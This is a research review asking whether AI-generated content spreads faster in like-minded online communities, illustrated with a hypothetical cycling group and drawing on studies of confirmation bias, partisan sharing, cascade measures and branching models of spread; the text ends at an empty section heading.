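# Does AI-generated content spread faster in like-minded communities when it confirms what members believe?

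## What the question asks and how spread is measured

People tend to accept and pass on claims that agree with what they already think. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video on request, makes such claims easy to produce for almost any audience. AI-made posts might therefore spread unusually fast in groups whose members already agree with them. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have studied parts of this question, often using different terms for the same thing.

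In a hypothetical Facebook group for people who cycle to work in one city, most members think that drivers block the bike lanes and that the police ignore it. One morning a member posts a picture of a police car parked across the bike lane on Station Road. An image generator made the picture from a one-line description.

### The terms

The picture is AI-generated content, meaning text, images, audio or video that a generative model produced wholly or largely. The word "largely" leaves some cases unclear. If the member had photographed a real police car and used an AI tool to move it two metres into the lane, people could reasonably classify the result either way. European law explicitly covers some of these borderline cases. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes labelling duties under the EU's AI Act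 for deepfakes (synthetic or altered images, audio or video that pass for real) and for certain published text that AI generated or manipulated.

Whether the picture is also misinformation depends on its caption. It is an illustration if the caption is "how Station Road feels", but false if the caption is "Station Road, 8 a.m. today". Misinformation means false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it knows that it is false. Academics disagree about the last part. Of the 150 who answered *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, 43% chose "false and misleading information" as their definition, while another 30% chose the same words with the condition that people spread it unintentionally. The wider definition is more practical for research on spread, because repost records don't show what the reposters knew. AI authorship and falsehood are separate properties, since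 a chatbot can write an accurate summary of a council meeting and a person can write a false rumour about it.

The cycling group is a value-based community, an at least partly online group whose members share values, an identity or an interest. Homophily, the tendency of people to be connected to others like themselves, helps such groups form. The picture is belief-confirming content for this group because its message agrees with what members already believe, but it would conflict with what most members of a group for police officers' families believe. Whether content is belief-confirming depends on both the item and the audience, so a researcher has to know something about each. Experimenters can ask participants what they believe, while people who study platforms from outside usually have to infer it from the group.

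Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, accept and remember information that agrees with one's beliefs, is often used to explain why it matters that content matches what members believe. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a standard review, uses the term mainly for selectivity that people are unaware of. That includes a cyclist who notices every blocked lane and forgets the clear ones, but not a lawyer who builds a one-sided case on purpose. The bias can also occur when people have no reason to prefer a particular answer, as in a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. They typically guessed something like "successive even numbers" and then tested only more even numbers, which could never reveal a broader rule such as "any three rising numbers".

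Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach, often one that favours their group. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals (getting the answer right, whatever it is) from directional goals (arriving at a particular answer). Kunda also argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a justification that looks reasonable. A realistic picture, such as one of a police car in a bike lane, can help them do that.

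It is very hard to tell from outside whether people accept a claim because it fits what they already believe or because they want it to be true. A cyclist may accept the picture because it fits the twenty blocked lanes she has seen this month, or because she would enjoy seeing the police embarrassed. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, discuss this as the "observational equivalence problem". What people want to be true is usually also what they believe to be true, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Celniker and Ditto asked participants separately whether a policy worked and whether they supported it, then had them judge the methods of a fictitious study. Prior beliefs and wishes both contributed to the bias. Share counts alone cannot separate the two, so a finding that confirming posts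 spread faster would not show which one was the reason.

### Believing, being persuaded and sharing

Three members of the cycling group see the picture. One believes it and scrolls on. Another suspects it is fake but reposts it because it makes a point about the police that she thinks is right. The third had no view about the police and now thinks they are part of the problem, but does not repost it. The picture changed only the third member's attitude, so the one person it persuaded did not help it spread. Content that confirms what people believe has, almost by definition, less room to change their minds, so experiments on AI's power to change minds are only indirect evidence of how fast a confirming post spreads.

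What people share can differ from what they believe. *Truth, Lies, and Social Ties* (2024) cites 2021 surveys in which Pennycook and colleagues asked people whether they would share various headlines. Their answers depended significantly more on whether a headline suited their politics than on whether it was true. Stated belief is also an imperfect measure of actual belief. In the expert survey, only 47% agreed that participants sincerely believe the misinformation they say they believe.

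### Three questions inside one

"Does AI content spread faster when it confirms what members believe?" can mean any of the following:

- (a) Does AI content spread faster when it confirms beliefs than when it conflicts with them?
- (b) Among belief-confirming items, does AI content spread faster than human-made content?
- (c) Is the advantage of confirming beliefs larger for AI content than for human-made content?

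Let S be the share rate, the fraction of people who see an item and then share it. A comparison of S(AI, confirms) with S(AI, conflicts) answers (a), and a comparison of S(AI, confirms) with S(human, confirms) answers (b). The last question needs all four rates, in a difference of differences:

$$[S(\text{AI, confirms}) - S(\text{AI, conflicts})] - [S(\text{human, confirms}) - S(\text{human, conflicts})]$$

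Suppose that 6% of the cyclists who see a confirming post share it, that 2% of those who see a conflicting post do, and that these rates are the same for AI-generated pictures and real photographs. AI content then spreads better when it confirms beliefs, by four percentage points, but human-made content does so by the same amount. The difference of differences is (6 − 2) − (6 − 2) = 0, so AI generation adds nothing to the effect of confirmation. The table compares this case with two other invented ones.

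| Invented case | AI: confirms / conflicts | Human: confirms / conflicts | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship makes no difference | 6% / 2% | 6% / 2% | yes | no | no |
| AI authorship lifts every post equally | 9% / 5% | 6% / 2% | yes | yes | no |
| AI authorship hurts only conflicting posts | 6% / 1% | 6% / 2% | yes | no | yes |

The pattern in the bottom row is quite plausible. People might excuse a synthetic look in a picture they agree with but criticize it in one they dislike. Confirmation would then increase the spread of AI content more than that of human-made content, even though AI content never spread faster than human-made content.

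The answer to (c) can depend on whether one subtracts the rates or divides them. If confirming and conflicting posts have rates of 9% and 3% for AI content and 6% and 2% for human content, the gap is larger for AI content (six points against four), but in both cases the confirming post does three times as well as the conflicting one. The estimate for (c) also combines four noisy rates, so it is noisier than an estimate that combines two. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the one-point effect in the table's bottom row, a researcher would need around 11,000 independent viewers for each of the four kinds of post. A null result on (c) from a few hundred people is therefore very weak evidence that the effect is absent.

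### Measures of spread

The share rate does not account for time, so strictly it does not measure how fast content spreads, although higher share rates tend to make posts spread faster and further. Researchers use several other measures, and replacing S in the formula with any of them could change the answer.

Speed is how much an item spreads per unit of time. It can be measured by the delay before the first repost or the number of shares in the first hour. Final size is the number of posts in the completed cascade, the chain or tree of reposts that starts from one item. A faster cascade can end up smaller. Suppose the generated picture of a police car collects 40 reposts in its first hour and stops at 50, while a real photograph of a blocked lane collects five an hour for 80 hours. The generated picture reached 40 reposts eight times as fast, but the photograph ended with 400, eight times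 the generated picture's total. Someone who counted only the first hour's reposts would wrongly conclude that the generated picture had the larger cascade.

Reach is the number of people who saw the item, or sometimes the number of separate communities where it appeared. A repost by an account with 100,000 followers adds one to the size of a cascade but may add thousands to its reach. Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain leading back to the original post. If three cyclists repost the picture directly from the first member, the depth is one, but if they repost it in a chain, each from the one before, the depth is three.

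Depth was meant to distinguish a broadcast from word of mouth, but it does so badly, because one long chain hanging off a huge broadcast makes the whole cascade look deep. Averaging the depth of all posts fails in a different case, when an item passes down a long chain and a celebrity at the end then broadcasts it. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed a measure that copes with both, the average distance between all pairs of posts in the cascade:

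$$\nu(T) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

Here *n* is the number of posts in the cascade *T*, and *d* is the number of steps on the shortest path between posts *i* and *j*. The sum counts each pair once, and there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. (Some papers call this average the Wiener index. Strictly, as *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (2020) has it, that name belongs to the summed distances and not to their average.)

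Four posts make six pairs. In a chain A–B–C–D, three pairs are one step apart, two are two steps apart, and A and D are three steps apart, so the average distance is (3 + 4 + 3)/6, or 1.67. In a star, where B, C and D all repost from A, three pairs are one step apart and the other three are two steps apart, because any path between B, C and D runs through A. The average distance is (3 + 6)/6, or 1.5.

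At four posts the two extremes barely differ, but at 100 posts the star has a structural virality of 1.98 and the chain has one of 33.7. The measure is therefore informative only for large cascades, which are rare. Goel and colleagues traced about a billion items on Twitter from 2011 and 2012 and found that the average cascade size was 1.3 and only 0.025% of cascades reached 100 posts. Even among picture and video cascades of 10,000 reposts or more, the median structural virality was below 3, close to that of a pure broadcast. Structural virality had a correlation with size of 0.2 for news and roughly zero for pictures and videos. In a sample of cascades that they plotted, they also saw no consistent relation with speed, so a cascade that is "viral" in this sense need not be large or fast. Calculating structural virality also requires knowing who copied whom, which researchers often have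 to reconstruct from timestamps and follower lists.

Engagement is the count of recorded reactions, such as likes, comments, upvotes and reposts. It is easy to collect but can be misread, because a comment calling a picture "obviously fake" adds as much to the count as one agreeing with it.

Most experiments measure sharing intention, which is how willing people say they are to share an item. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, compared the answers of 993 survey participants with the number of times the same political headlines had been shared on Twitter. The correlation was 0.44. An increase of 20 percentage points in the proportion of participants willing to share a headline corresponded to about ten times as many shares on Twitter. This is decent support for using intentions to rank headlines, at least American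 political ones, but weaker support for the way experiments on AI content use them. Mosleh and colleagues did not observe whether the individuals who said they would share a headline did so, and they warned that an experimental change may not affect real sharing in the same way as it affects stated intentions.

### What each kind of study can show

An experimenter can show randomly chosen people the same claim from a human or an AI author and measure belief and sharing intention separately. Stefkovics and Gere (2026) did this in 27 European countries in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*. If the items also vary in whether they fit participants' views, this design can in principle answer all three questions, but only for intentions and only for the items the researchers picked. Persuasion experiments measure changes in attitude, not sharing. Mathematical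 models of person-to-person sharing show what a given share rate would lead to, but the rate has to come from data.

Observational studies record what people actually repost, but AI posts also differ from human-made ones in topic, tone, poster and timing, so a difference in spread may have nothing to do with AI. Researchers also have to work out which posts are AI-made. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) used a language model to read Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to misleading posts. This method leaves out accurate AI content and anything that nobody corrected. In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) ran an image classifier over Reddit posts, but classifiers mislabel some AI images as human-made and some human-made images as AI.

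Documented cases can show that somebody made an AI image for a particular audience and that the audience shared it. They cannot be used to estimate how often such images spread, because images that nobody shared are seldom documented. In the Twitter data, about one item in a million went truly viral.

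## Why people share what fits their beliefs, and what AI could change

Psychologists have several explanations for why the cyclists might repost the picture of the police car more readily than other people would. More than one can apply to the same person at once, but they have different implications for what would make people share less and what an image generator would have to get right.

### Explanations of sharing

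Confirmation bias is the simplest explanation. The picture seems true to a cyclist because it matches what she has seen, and she shares things that seem true. If this is why she shares it, she should be just as ready to share an unflattering picture that matches her experience, such as one of a cyclist running the red light at the end of Station Road.

In theories of motivated reasoning and identity, whether she shares a picture depends first on how it affects her group. The red-light picture makes cyclists look bad, so she would not share it, however plausible it is. In *Identity concerns drive belief*, Pereira, Harris and Van Bavel (2023) tested these two ideas against each other and against a third, that people prefer news that supports their values.

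Van Bavel and Pereira, in *The partisan brain*, describe political belief as a trade-off between goals. Slightly shortened, their formula is:

$$V = w_1\,\text{Accuracy} - (w_2\,\text{Belonging} + w_3\,\text{Epistemic} + w_4\,\text{Existential} + w_5\,\text{Status} + \dots)$$

*V* is the value a person places on holding an accurate belief, and each *w* is the weight of one goal. If accuracy counts for 5 and the other goals add up to 7, *V* is −2 and the person sides with the party, whether or not the party is right. Accuracy and belonging have no common unit, so the formula is more a summary of the theory than a tool for calculation. It implies that people should become less partisan if somebody pays them to be accurate or they find belonging outside politics. For scientists and jurors, whose groups prize accuracy, the minus sign can become a plus. Van Bavel, Rathje and colleagues (2024),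 in *Updating the identity-based model of belief*, extended the model from believing false claims to spreading them.

People can also share an item for the group's sake without believing it. Marie and Petersen (2025), in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, argue that people share partisan news partly to be liked by like-minded followers and to prompt them to act. The cyclist might post the picture in the cycling group but not in a family chat that includes a police officer. Her beliefs are the same in both places, so confirmation bias alone cannot explain the difference.

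Another possibility is that people care about accuracy but don't think about it when they decide what to share. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* calls this the inattention account and contrasts it with the view that people share falsehoods knowingly, for example to troll. A reminder about accuracy should reduce the sharing of false news if people weren't thinking about accuracy, but should do little if they already knew the news was false. Such reminders do help in experiments. However, *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* suggests that some of the evidence may instead reflect differences in how researchers worded their questions about sharing and accuracy. Inattention alone also doesn't explain why people prefer items that confirm their beliefs. Something else, such as the hope of likes, must guide their choices when they aren't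 thinking about accuracy.

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, attribute much of the sharing of misinformation to habit. Likes and comments reward people for sharing, and after enough repetition they share almost automatically, with little thought about whether an item is true or which side it helps. Habit should therefore increase the sharing of everything and weaken the preference for confirming items. In one of their experiments, participants with weak habits shared 21% of the headlines that agreed with their politics and 3% of those that didn't, while participants with strong habits shared 45% and 16%. The preference is weaker among participants with strong habits if measured as a ratio, which falls from 7 to under 3, but stronger if measured as a gap, which grows from 18 percentage points to 29.

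The percentages are shaky. Clearer Thinking's *Report #12* (2025) examined a different experiment in the same paper and found so many errors that the evaluators decided not to replicate it. For instance, the experiment's "weak habit" group was defined by a score below the scale's minimum. A brief check of the experiment on political headlines found many of the same problems. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious many of these problems are.

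Apart from people's motives, a platform's ranking by engagement can affect how far a post spreads. If a feed favours posts that get many reactions, a post that pleases the cycling group will reach more of its members. USC Today quotes Anderson, who co-wrote the habit paper, blaming "algorithms that prioritize engagement" for rewarding habitual sharing. Ranking could make confirming posts spread further even if everyone who saw a post was equally likely to share it. The share rate would not capture this effect, because it measures only what people do after seeing the post.

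The right-hand column of this table is an inference from each explanation, not a finding.

| Explanation | Sharing should fall when | What a generated picture would need |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | the person learns that the claim is false | to look plausible |
| Motivated reasoning and identity | the audience disagrees, or accuracy starts to matter more | to flatter the group or embarrass its opponents |
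| Inattention | something reminds the person about accuracy | to draw attention to anything except its accuracy |
| Habit | the platform stops rewarding shares | only to appear in the feed |
| Ranking by engagement | the feed shows posts in order of time | to get reactions early |

Realism matters most in the top row. If identity is the main motive, an obvious cartoon of a police car squashing a bicycle might work as well as a convincing photograph. Some creators seem to assume this. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) found that creators of this kind of propaganda in India wanted to persuade more than to deceive, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

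### "Lazy" or partisan?

The best-known dispute among these researchers is whether people fall for false political news because they don't think enough or because they are partisan. It began with the counterintuitive prediction that good reasoners are more likely than bad ones to believe false headlines that suit their politics. The prediction comes from a theory called motivated System 2 reasoning, according to which people use deliberate thought to defend their side.

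Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Lazy, not biased*, which reports two studies with 3,446 participants in total. In the first, 802 people rated 15 true and 15 false headlines, some favourable to Democrats, some to Republicans and some neutral. They also took a test of whether they stop to check an intuitive answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Most people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

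Participants who did better on the test were not more likely to believe false headlines that suited their politics. Among Hillary Clinton's supporters, the correlation between test scores and the perceived accuracy of false pro-Democrat headlines was −0.25. Among Donald Trump's supporters, the correlation for false pro-Republican headlines was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. The results for willingness to share did not support the theory either. Participants were also better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines suited their politics. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for fake news more because of "lazy thinking" than because of partisan bias as such.

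Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues (2021) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing*. They linked psychological surveys of over 2,300 American Twitter users to what those users had shared, to test whether people share fake news because they are "ignorant and lazy", want to disrupt society or want to attack their political opponents. They found evidence against ignorance, some support for disruption and strong support for partisanship. People who said they hated their opponents were the most likely to share political fake news. The researchers argue that the same motives also lead people to share partisan stories from reputable newspapers.

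Pennycook and Rand mainly analysed belief, while Osmundsen and colleagues analysed real sharing. But even for belief alone, the "lazy" and "biased" explanations can both be true. A reader might accept 70% of true headlines and 35% of false ones when they suit her politics, but 45% and 20% when they don't. She would be better at telling true from false among the headlines that suit her politics (a gap of 35 points against 25), which is the pattern Pennycook and Rand reported. She would also be biased, because she accepts those headlines more often whether they are true or false. More careful thought could improve her judgement of both congenial and uncongenial headlines without changing that bias.

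Later work has mostly given partisanship more weight. *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?* cites two reanalyses for the argument that Pennycook and Rand underestimated it. PsyPost's *Troubling study shows politics can trump truth to a surprising degree* describes an experiment in which a headline's political fit had 1.4 to 2.2 times as much influence on belief as its truth. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, found that paying people for correct answers reduced partisan bias by about 30%, so at least part of the bias is motivational. The rest could come from honest differences in prior belief, or from motives that a bonus of up to a dollar is too small to shift. None of these researchers doubts that people prefer news that fits their views, but they disagree about why.

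### A simple model of spread

A small preference in individuals can make a large difference to a cascade. Let *k* be the number of people who see each share and *h* the fraction of them who hold the belief that the item confirms. Believers share the item with probability *p* and everyone else with probability *q*. On average, each share then leads to *R* further shares:

$$R = k[hp + (1-h)q]$$

*R* works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. Suppose that each share reaches 60 people, and that 2% of believers and 0.5% of the others share the item. In a mixed audience, where half hold the belief, *R* is 60 × (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.005), or 0.75. In a like-minded audience, where 90% hold it, *R* is 1.11.

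The difference between 0.75 and 1.11 matters so much because 1 lies between them. When *R* is below 1, each round of sharing is on average smaller than the one before, and the cascade dies out. The original post leads to *R* reposts on average, those lead to *R*² more, and so on, so the expected size of the cascade, counting the original, is:

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

| Fraction who hold the belief (*h*) | *R* | Expected cascade size |
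|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 4 posts |
| 60% | 0.84 | 6 posts |
| 70% | 0.93 | 14 posts |
| 75% | 0.975 | 40 posts |
| 90% | 1.11 | no limit in the model |

With these numbers, *R* reaches 1 when about 78% of the audience hold the belief. Raising that proportion from 50% to 60% adds two posts to the average cascade, but raising it from 70% to 75% adds 26. Even at an *R* of 1.11, about four in five cascades die out if people decide independently, because often none of the first 60 viewers share the post.

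An *R* of 0.75 is already high. Goel and colleagues found an average size of 1.3 posts on Twitter, which would correspond to an *R* of about 0.23, although that average covers very different items.

*R* doesn't measure how quickly people share. Suppose *R* is 0.75 and people who share the picture do so one hour after seeing it. The expected total after six hours is about 3.5 posts. If they take six hours to share it instead, the expected total at that point is 1.75. Both cascades eventually reach an expected 4 posts. Shorter delays make the picture spread faster but not further, at least as long as people remain interested. If the group loses interest after a day, the slower cascade stops at an expected total of about 3 posts.

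The model leaves out several things that matter in real communities:

- Saturation. A group of 2,000 cyclists runs out of people who haven't seen the picture, so no cascade inside it can grow forever.
- Overlapping contacts. Members of a close group follow many of the same people, and some of the 60 who see a share will have seen the picture already. If just 6 of them have, the 1.11 falls to about 1. Like-minded groups may well be the ones with the most overlap, which would cancel some of their advantage.
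- Unequal reach. A few accounts have far more than 60 viewers, and one share from them can matter more than the whole chain before it.
- Changes in *p*. Marie and Petersen found in an experiment that people were more willing to share congenial headlines with an imagined group of allies than with one of opponents, so *p* may itself rise with *h*. At an *h* of 70%, an increase in *p* from 2% to 2.5% would take *R* from 0.93 to 1.14.

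Overlap and a rising *p* have opposite effects, and the model cannot show which is larger. It is useful mainly for separating several changes that people tend to lump together when they say that AI makes content "spread".

### What AI could change

AI may make each item more appealing, which would raise *p*. Near the threshold, even a small increase can make cascades much larger. In the mixed audience, raising *p* from 2% to 2.75% takes *R* from 0.75 to 0.975 and the expected cascade from 4 posts to 40. Far below the threshold, at an *R* of 0.23, making every viewer 50% more likely to share increases the size of the average cascade by only about 18%.

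AI could also help people match items to their audiences. Someone who wants attention for the incident on Station Road could post one picture to a mixed audience, where only half are likely to agree with it. Or they could generate a picture of a parked police car for the cyclists and one of a cyclist swearing at an officer for the police families' group. Each version would then reach an audience with a high *h*. People have always been able to do this by hand, but every extra version used to take extra work. In *Generative Propaganda*, the practical benefits of AI were largely of this kind, as it made communicating across languages and across formats such as text and video more efficient.

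The number of items is the simplest change. If *N* similar items spread independently, the expected total is:

$$\text{posts} = \frac{N}{1-R}, \qquad \text{views} = \frac{kN}{1-R}$$

In the mixed audience, one picture leads to an expected 4 posts and 240 views, and ten pictures lead to 40 posts and 2,400 views. Nobody is more likely to share any one picture, and *p*, *q* and *R* stay the same, as does the comparison between AI and human-made posts of the same kind. A member who noticed ten times as many AI pictures in her feed might still reasonably say that AI content was spreading very fast.

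Finally, AI could shorten the time between an event and the first item that fits a group's view of it. If the police car parks at 8:00, someone can post a generated picture in the group by 8:05, while a volunteer with Photoshop might need until the evening. This is separate from the delay between seeing a post and sharing it, which depends on the reader. An earlier start makes the whole cascade happen sooner, but it makes the cascade larger only if the picture arrives while people still care, or before a correction or a competing picture does.

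### The slopaganda argument

Klincewicz, Alfano and Fard (2025), in *Slopaganda*, make the fullest case that these changes together produce something new. The title combines "propaganda" with "slop", a word for unwanted AI-generated content, and refers to slop spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They argue that slopaganda differs from older propaganda by orders of magnitude in scale, scope and speed. Scale means large volumes at low cost, scope means variety and personalisation, and speed means that social networks and algorithms spread the content faster than older media could.

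Klincewicz and colleagues' argument depends mainly on personalisation. A newspaper looks the same to every reader, and bots and recommendation algorithms later made it easy to repeat a message but didn't tailor it. A generative model can write a different version for each audience, using clues such as a person's contacts and past clicks. Klincewicz and colleagues connect this with confirmation bias because an operator could estimate what someone already believes, "however imperfectly", and then supply content that reinforces it. They add that repetition makes claims seem truer, and that false information continues to influence people after a correction. They expect only small effects on each person, but think that such effects across hundreds of millions of people could change an election.

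In the model, scale corresponds to *N* and scope mostly to fit. The speed at which posts spread is harder to attribute to AI, since human-made posts travel through the same networks. AI clearly shortens the time it takes to make an item, but that does not show that each item then spreads faster.

The evidence in the paper is also mostly indirect. Its longer examples, such as the identical scripts that Sinclair made its local American television stations read, do not involve generative AI. The AI examples from the 2024 US presidential campaign, including the images Trump posted to suggest that Taylor Swift had endorsed him, do not meet the paper's own definition of slopaganda because they were single posts that relied on a famous person's audience. Klincewicz and colleagues acknowledge this and present the cases as signs of what may come.

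The definition of slopaganda includes the word "unwanted", yet the paper later warns about AI that produces "content that people want to hear". The second description seems to fit like-minded communities better. A cyclist who reposts the picture of the police car wants it in her feed, so her demand for such pictures matters at least as much as the supply.

### The demand argument

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand limits the spread of misinformation. They say more supply would increase its spread only if people were looking for misinformation and failing to find it, and they see no evidence of this. False stories are already plentiful, cheap to make and rarely behind paywalls, yet the average internet user consumes very little of them. A small group of very active users accounts for much of the consumption. These users differ from others in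 being more likely to seek out such stories, often because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans.

They also point out that attention is finite, which undermines the assumption that ten items spread independently. Suppose the cyclists will look at only a limited number of pictures of blocked bike lanes, so ten generated pictures have to divide the audience that one would have had. Each share then reaches 6 people instead of 60, and *R* falls from 0.75 to 0.075. The ten pictures together get about 65 views, compared with 240 for the single one. This is an extreme case, because generated pictures would also take attention from other posts, not just from each other. But it shows that the tenfold gain is an upper limit, and that flooding a small group with pictures could even reduce total views.

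Simon and colleagues are similarly doubtful about quality and personalisation. Photoshop has long allowed people to make convincing fakes, but many don't bother, perhaps because a polished image can look less authentic. AI can also improve reliable news, which is much more common than misinformation. They calculate that AI would therefore have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance towards misinformation. AI can write a message for a particular person but does not deliver it, and they think the cost of reaching people is the main obstacle. They also say that tailored political messages have had small effects, and that language models had no direct information about their users. That last point describes the systems of 2023 and is the part of the argument most likely to be out of date. They note that most of their evidence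 comes from wealthy democracies.

Their view of the overall risk has changed little. In a later article, *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay still called current concerns "overblown in light of the available evidence". A Brookings article takes a middle position, arguing that many of the fears are exaggerated but that AI will change how people produce and spread misinformation, perhaps profoundly.

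The demand argument is convincing about the total amount of misinformation that a population consumes. It is weaker for like-minded communities, because the active partisans who want such content are likely to gather there. *R* can be above 1 in a few hundred groups even when the national average is very low. Supply may also matter sometimes. In Brookings' *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*, Osmundsen and colleagues argue that partisans search for material to use against their opponents, and that Republicans turn to fake news because mainstream outlets offer too little that fits their views. Partisans who struggle to find such material might welcome AI that can generate it.

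Simon and colleagues reasonably reply that the details of a false story matter less than the broad narrative it supports. If so, people can usually find a substitute for AI-generated content, and AI adds most where substitutes are scarce, such as in the first minutes after an event or in a group too small for propagandists to target. If someone has an old photograph of another police car in another bike lane, it would work nearly as well for the cyclists.

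## Evidence on human-made content in like-minded groups

Posts that matched their readers' beliefs had an advantage in spreading long before AI could generate them. The size of that advantage is the baseline for any result about AI content. Estimates of it depend heavily on how researchers measure it, and the best-known study of how news spreads online does not measure it.

### True and false news on Twitter

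Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. They searched for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, then collected the retweets of the tweet each reply answered. False stories spread further and faster than true ones in every category of news, and the difference was largest for politics. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, even with the original poster's followers, activity and account age held constant. Bots sped up true and false stories about equally, so they don't explain the difference.

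The true stories in this sample were doubtful enough for a fact-checker to look into, so they may not be typical of accurate news. To check this, three students assessed 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and the results were nearly the same. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* reports a similar gap during France's 2017 presidential election, when users shared each false story 27 times on average and debunkings of those stories 7 times. Links to the false stories appeared in only 4,888 of 60 million tweets.

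Vosoughi and colleagues tested whether false stories were more novel than true ones. For about 5,000 users, they compared the topics of the stories each user retweeted with the topics of tweets that user had seen in the previous 60 days. False stories were less like what users had already seen, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers had no measure of what readers believed, so they did not test whether false stories do well because they tell people what they want to hear.

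Novelty complicates the idea that confirmation drives sharing. In the cycling group, the hundredth picture of a blocked bike lane would fit members' beliefs perfectly but contain little new. A picture can be both confirming and novel, for example if it shows the police blocking a lane in a way nobody has seen before. But if people do prefer new information, posts that only repeat a group's usual complaint are at a disadvantage, which could partly offset the benefit of confirming what members believe.

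Vosoughi and colleagues also found that false stories had deeper cascades with higher structural virality, which seemed to mean that they spread more from person to person and less by broadcast. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the data by comparing only cascades of the same size, and the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) gives the example of a true story and a false story that each reached 100 people. Nobody could tell which was which from the pattern of retweets. When Juul and Ugander made the same comparison with Goel and colleagues' cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions, the differences in shape remained, so the method can find such differences where they exist.

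False news therefore seems to spread in much the same way as true news, except that each person is more likely to pass it on. In the branching model, raising that likelihood by 70% increases the average cascade only from 1.3 posts to 1.6 if *R* starts at 0.23, but from 2 posts to nearly 7 if *R* starts at 0.5.

If confirming posts also spread further simply because each viewer is more likely to share them, their cascades should be larger but have the same shape as other cascades of their size. An ordinary shape would therefore not be evidence against an effect of confirmation. Shape is also hard to measure in the large cascades where it is informative. According to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), the potential for error in reconstructing who copied whom increases with cascade size.

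### Conspiracy and science pages on Facebook

Facebook pages about conspiracy theories are closer to the like-minded communities in question. Del Vicario, Bessi and colleagues (2015), in *Echo chambers in the age of misinformation*, collected every post from 67 public pages between 2010 and 2014. Some of the pages spread conspiracy theories and the others spread science news. Each user received a score based on the fraction of their likes that went to conspiracy posts, ϱ:

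$$\sigma = 2\varrho - 1$$

Del Vicario and colleagues scored users from −1, for someone who liked only science posts, to 1, for someone who liked only conspiracy posts. When a post passed from one user to another, they multiplied the two scores to measure how alike the users were. The product is 0.72 for two conspiracy readers with scores of 0.8 and 0.9, and −0.32 for a conspiracy reader with 0.8 and a moderate science reader with −0.4.

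Del Vicario and colleagues found that posts passed almost entirely between people on the same side, and concluded that this homogeneity was "the primary driver" of spread. Overlapping teams found related patterns among 1.2 million Facebook users. In *Viral Misinformation* (2014), users with more like-minded friends were more engaged. In *Science vs Conspiracy* (2015), Bessi, Coletto and colleagues found that regular readers of conspiracy news kept more to that kind of content than readers of science news kept to theirs.

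"Driver" is too strong a word for this evidence. If 95% of a conspiracy reader's friends on these pages were also conspiracy readers, about 95% of the links would join like-minded people even if everyone shared posts at random. Showing that likeness makes people share more would require knowing how many people on each side saw a post and did not share it, which Facebook's public data did not include. The scores are also somewhat circular. They come from likes on the same pages whose posts the users shared, so a person who shares conspiracy posts is likely to score as a conspiracy reader.

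One result suggests that content doesn't always spread furthest among the most like-minded people. The largest science cascades had an average likeness of 0.5 to 0.8, but the largest conspiracy cascades averaged only about 0.25. A cascade would average 0.25 if every sharer gave three quarters of their likes to conspiracy posts and the rest to science. The conspiracy posts that spread furthest may have done so because they also appealed to people outside the most committed group.

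The study is more useful on speed, which it measured as the time between the first and last share. About 41% of conspiracy cascades and 39% of science cascades ended within five hours. Only 18% of conspiracy cascades lasted more than a day, compared with 27% of science cascades. Among conspiracy posts, longer-lasting cascades also tended to be larger, so a quick burst of sharing was not a sign that a post had spread widely. However, both groups of posts suited their own readers, so comparing them shows how the two communities differ, but not how posts that fit a community differ from posts that don't.

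Del Vicario and colleagues also built a simulation in which users share an item only if it is close enough to their own opinion. The simulation reproduced the typical sizes of real cascades well, but it cannot show that agreement causes sharing because it assumes this. The researchers fitted one version to two "troll" pages, which posted deliberate, sarcastic falsehoods. In that version, about 19 of the 23 people in an average cascade were first sharers, and the rest got the post from another user. Most of the spread on such pages may therefore depend on who has chosen to follow them, more than on long chains of believers.

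### What partisans share on real platforms

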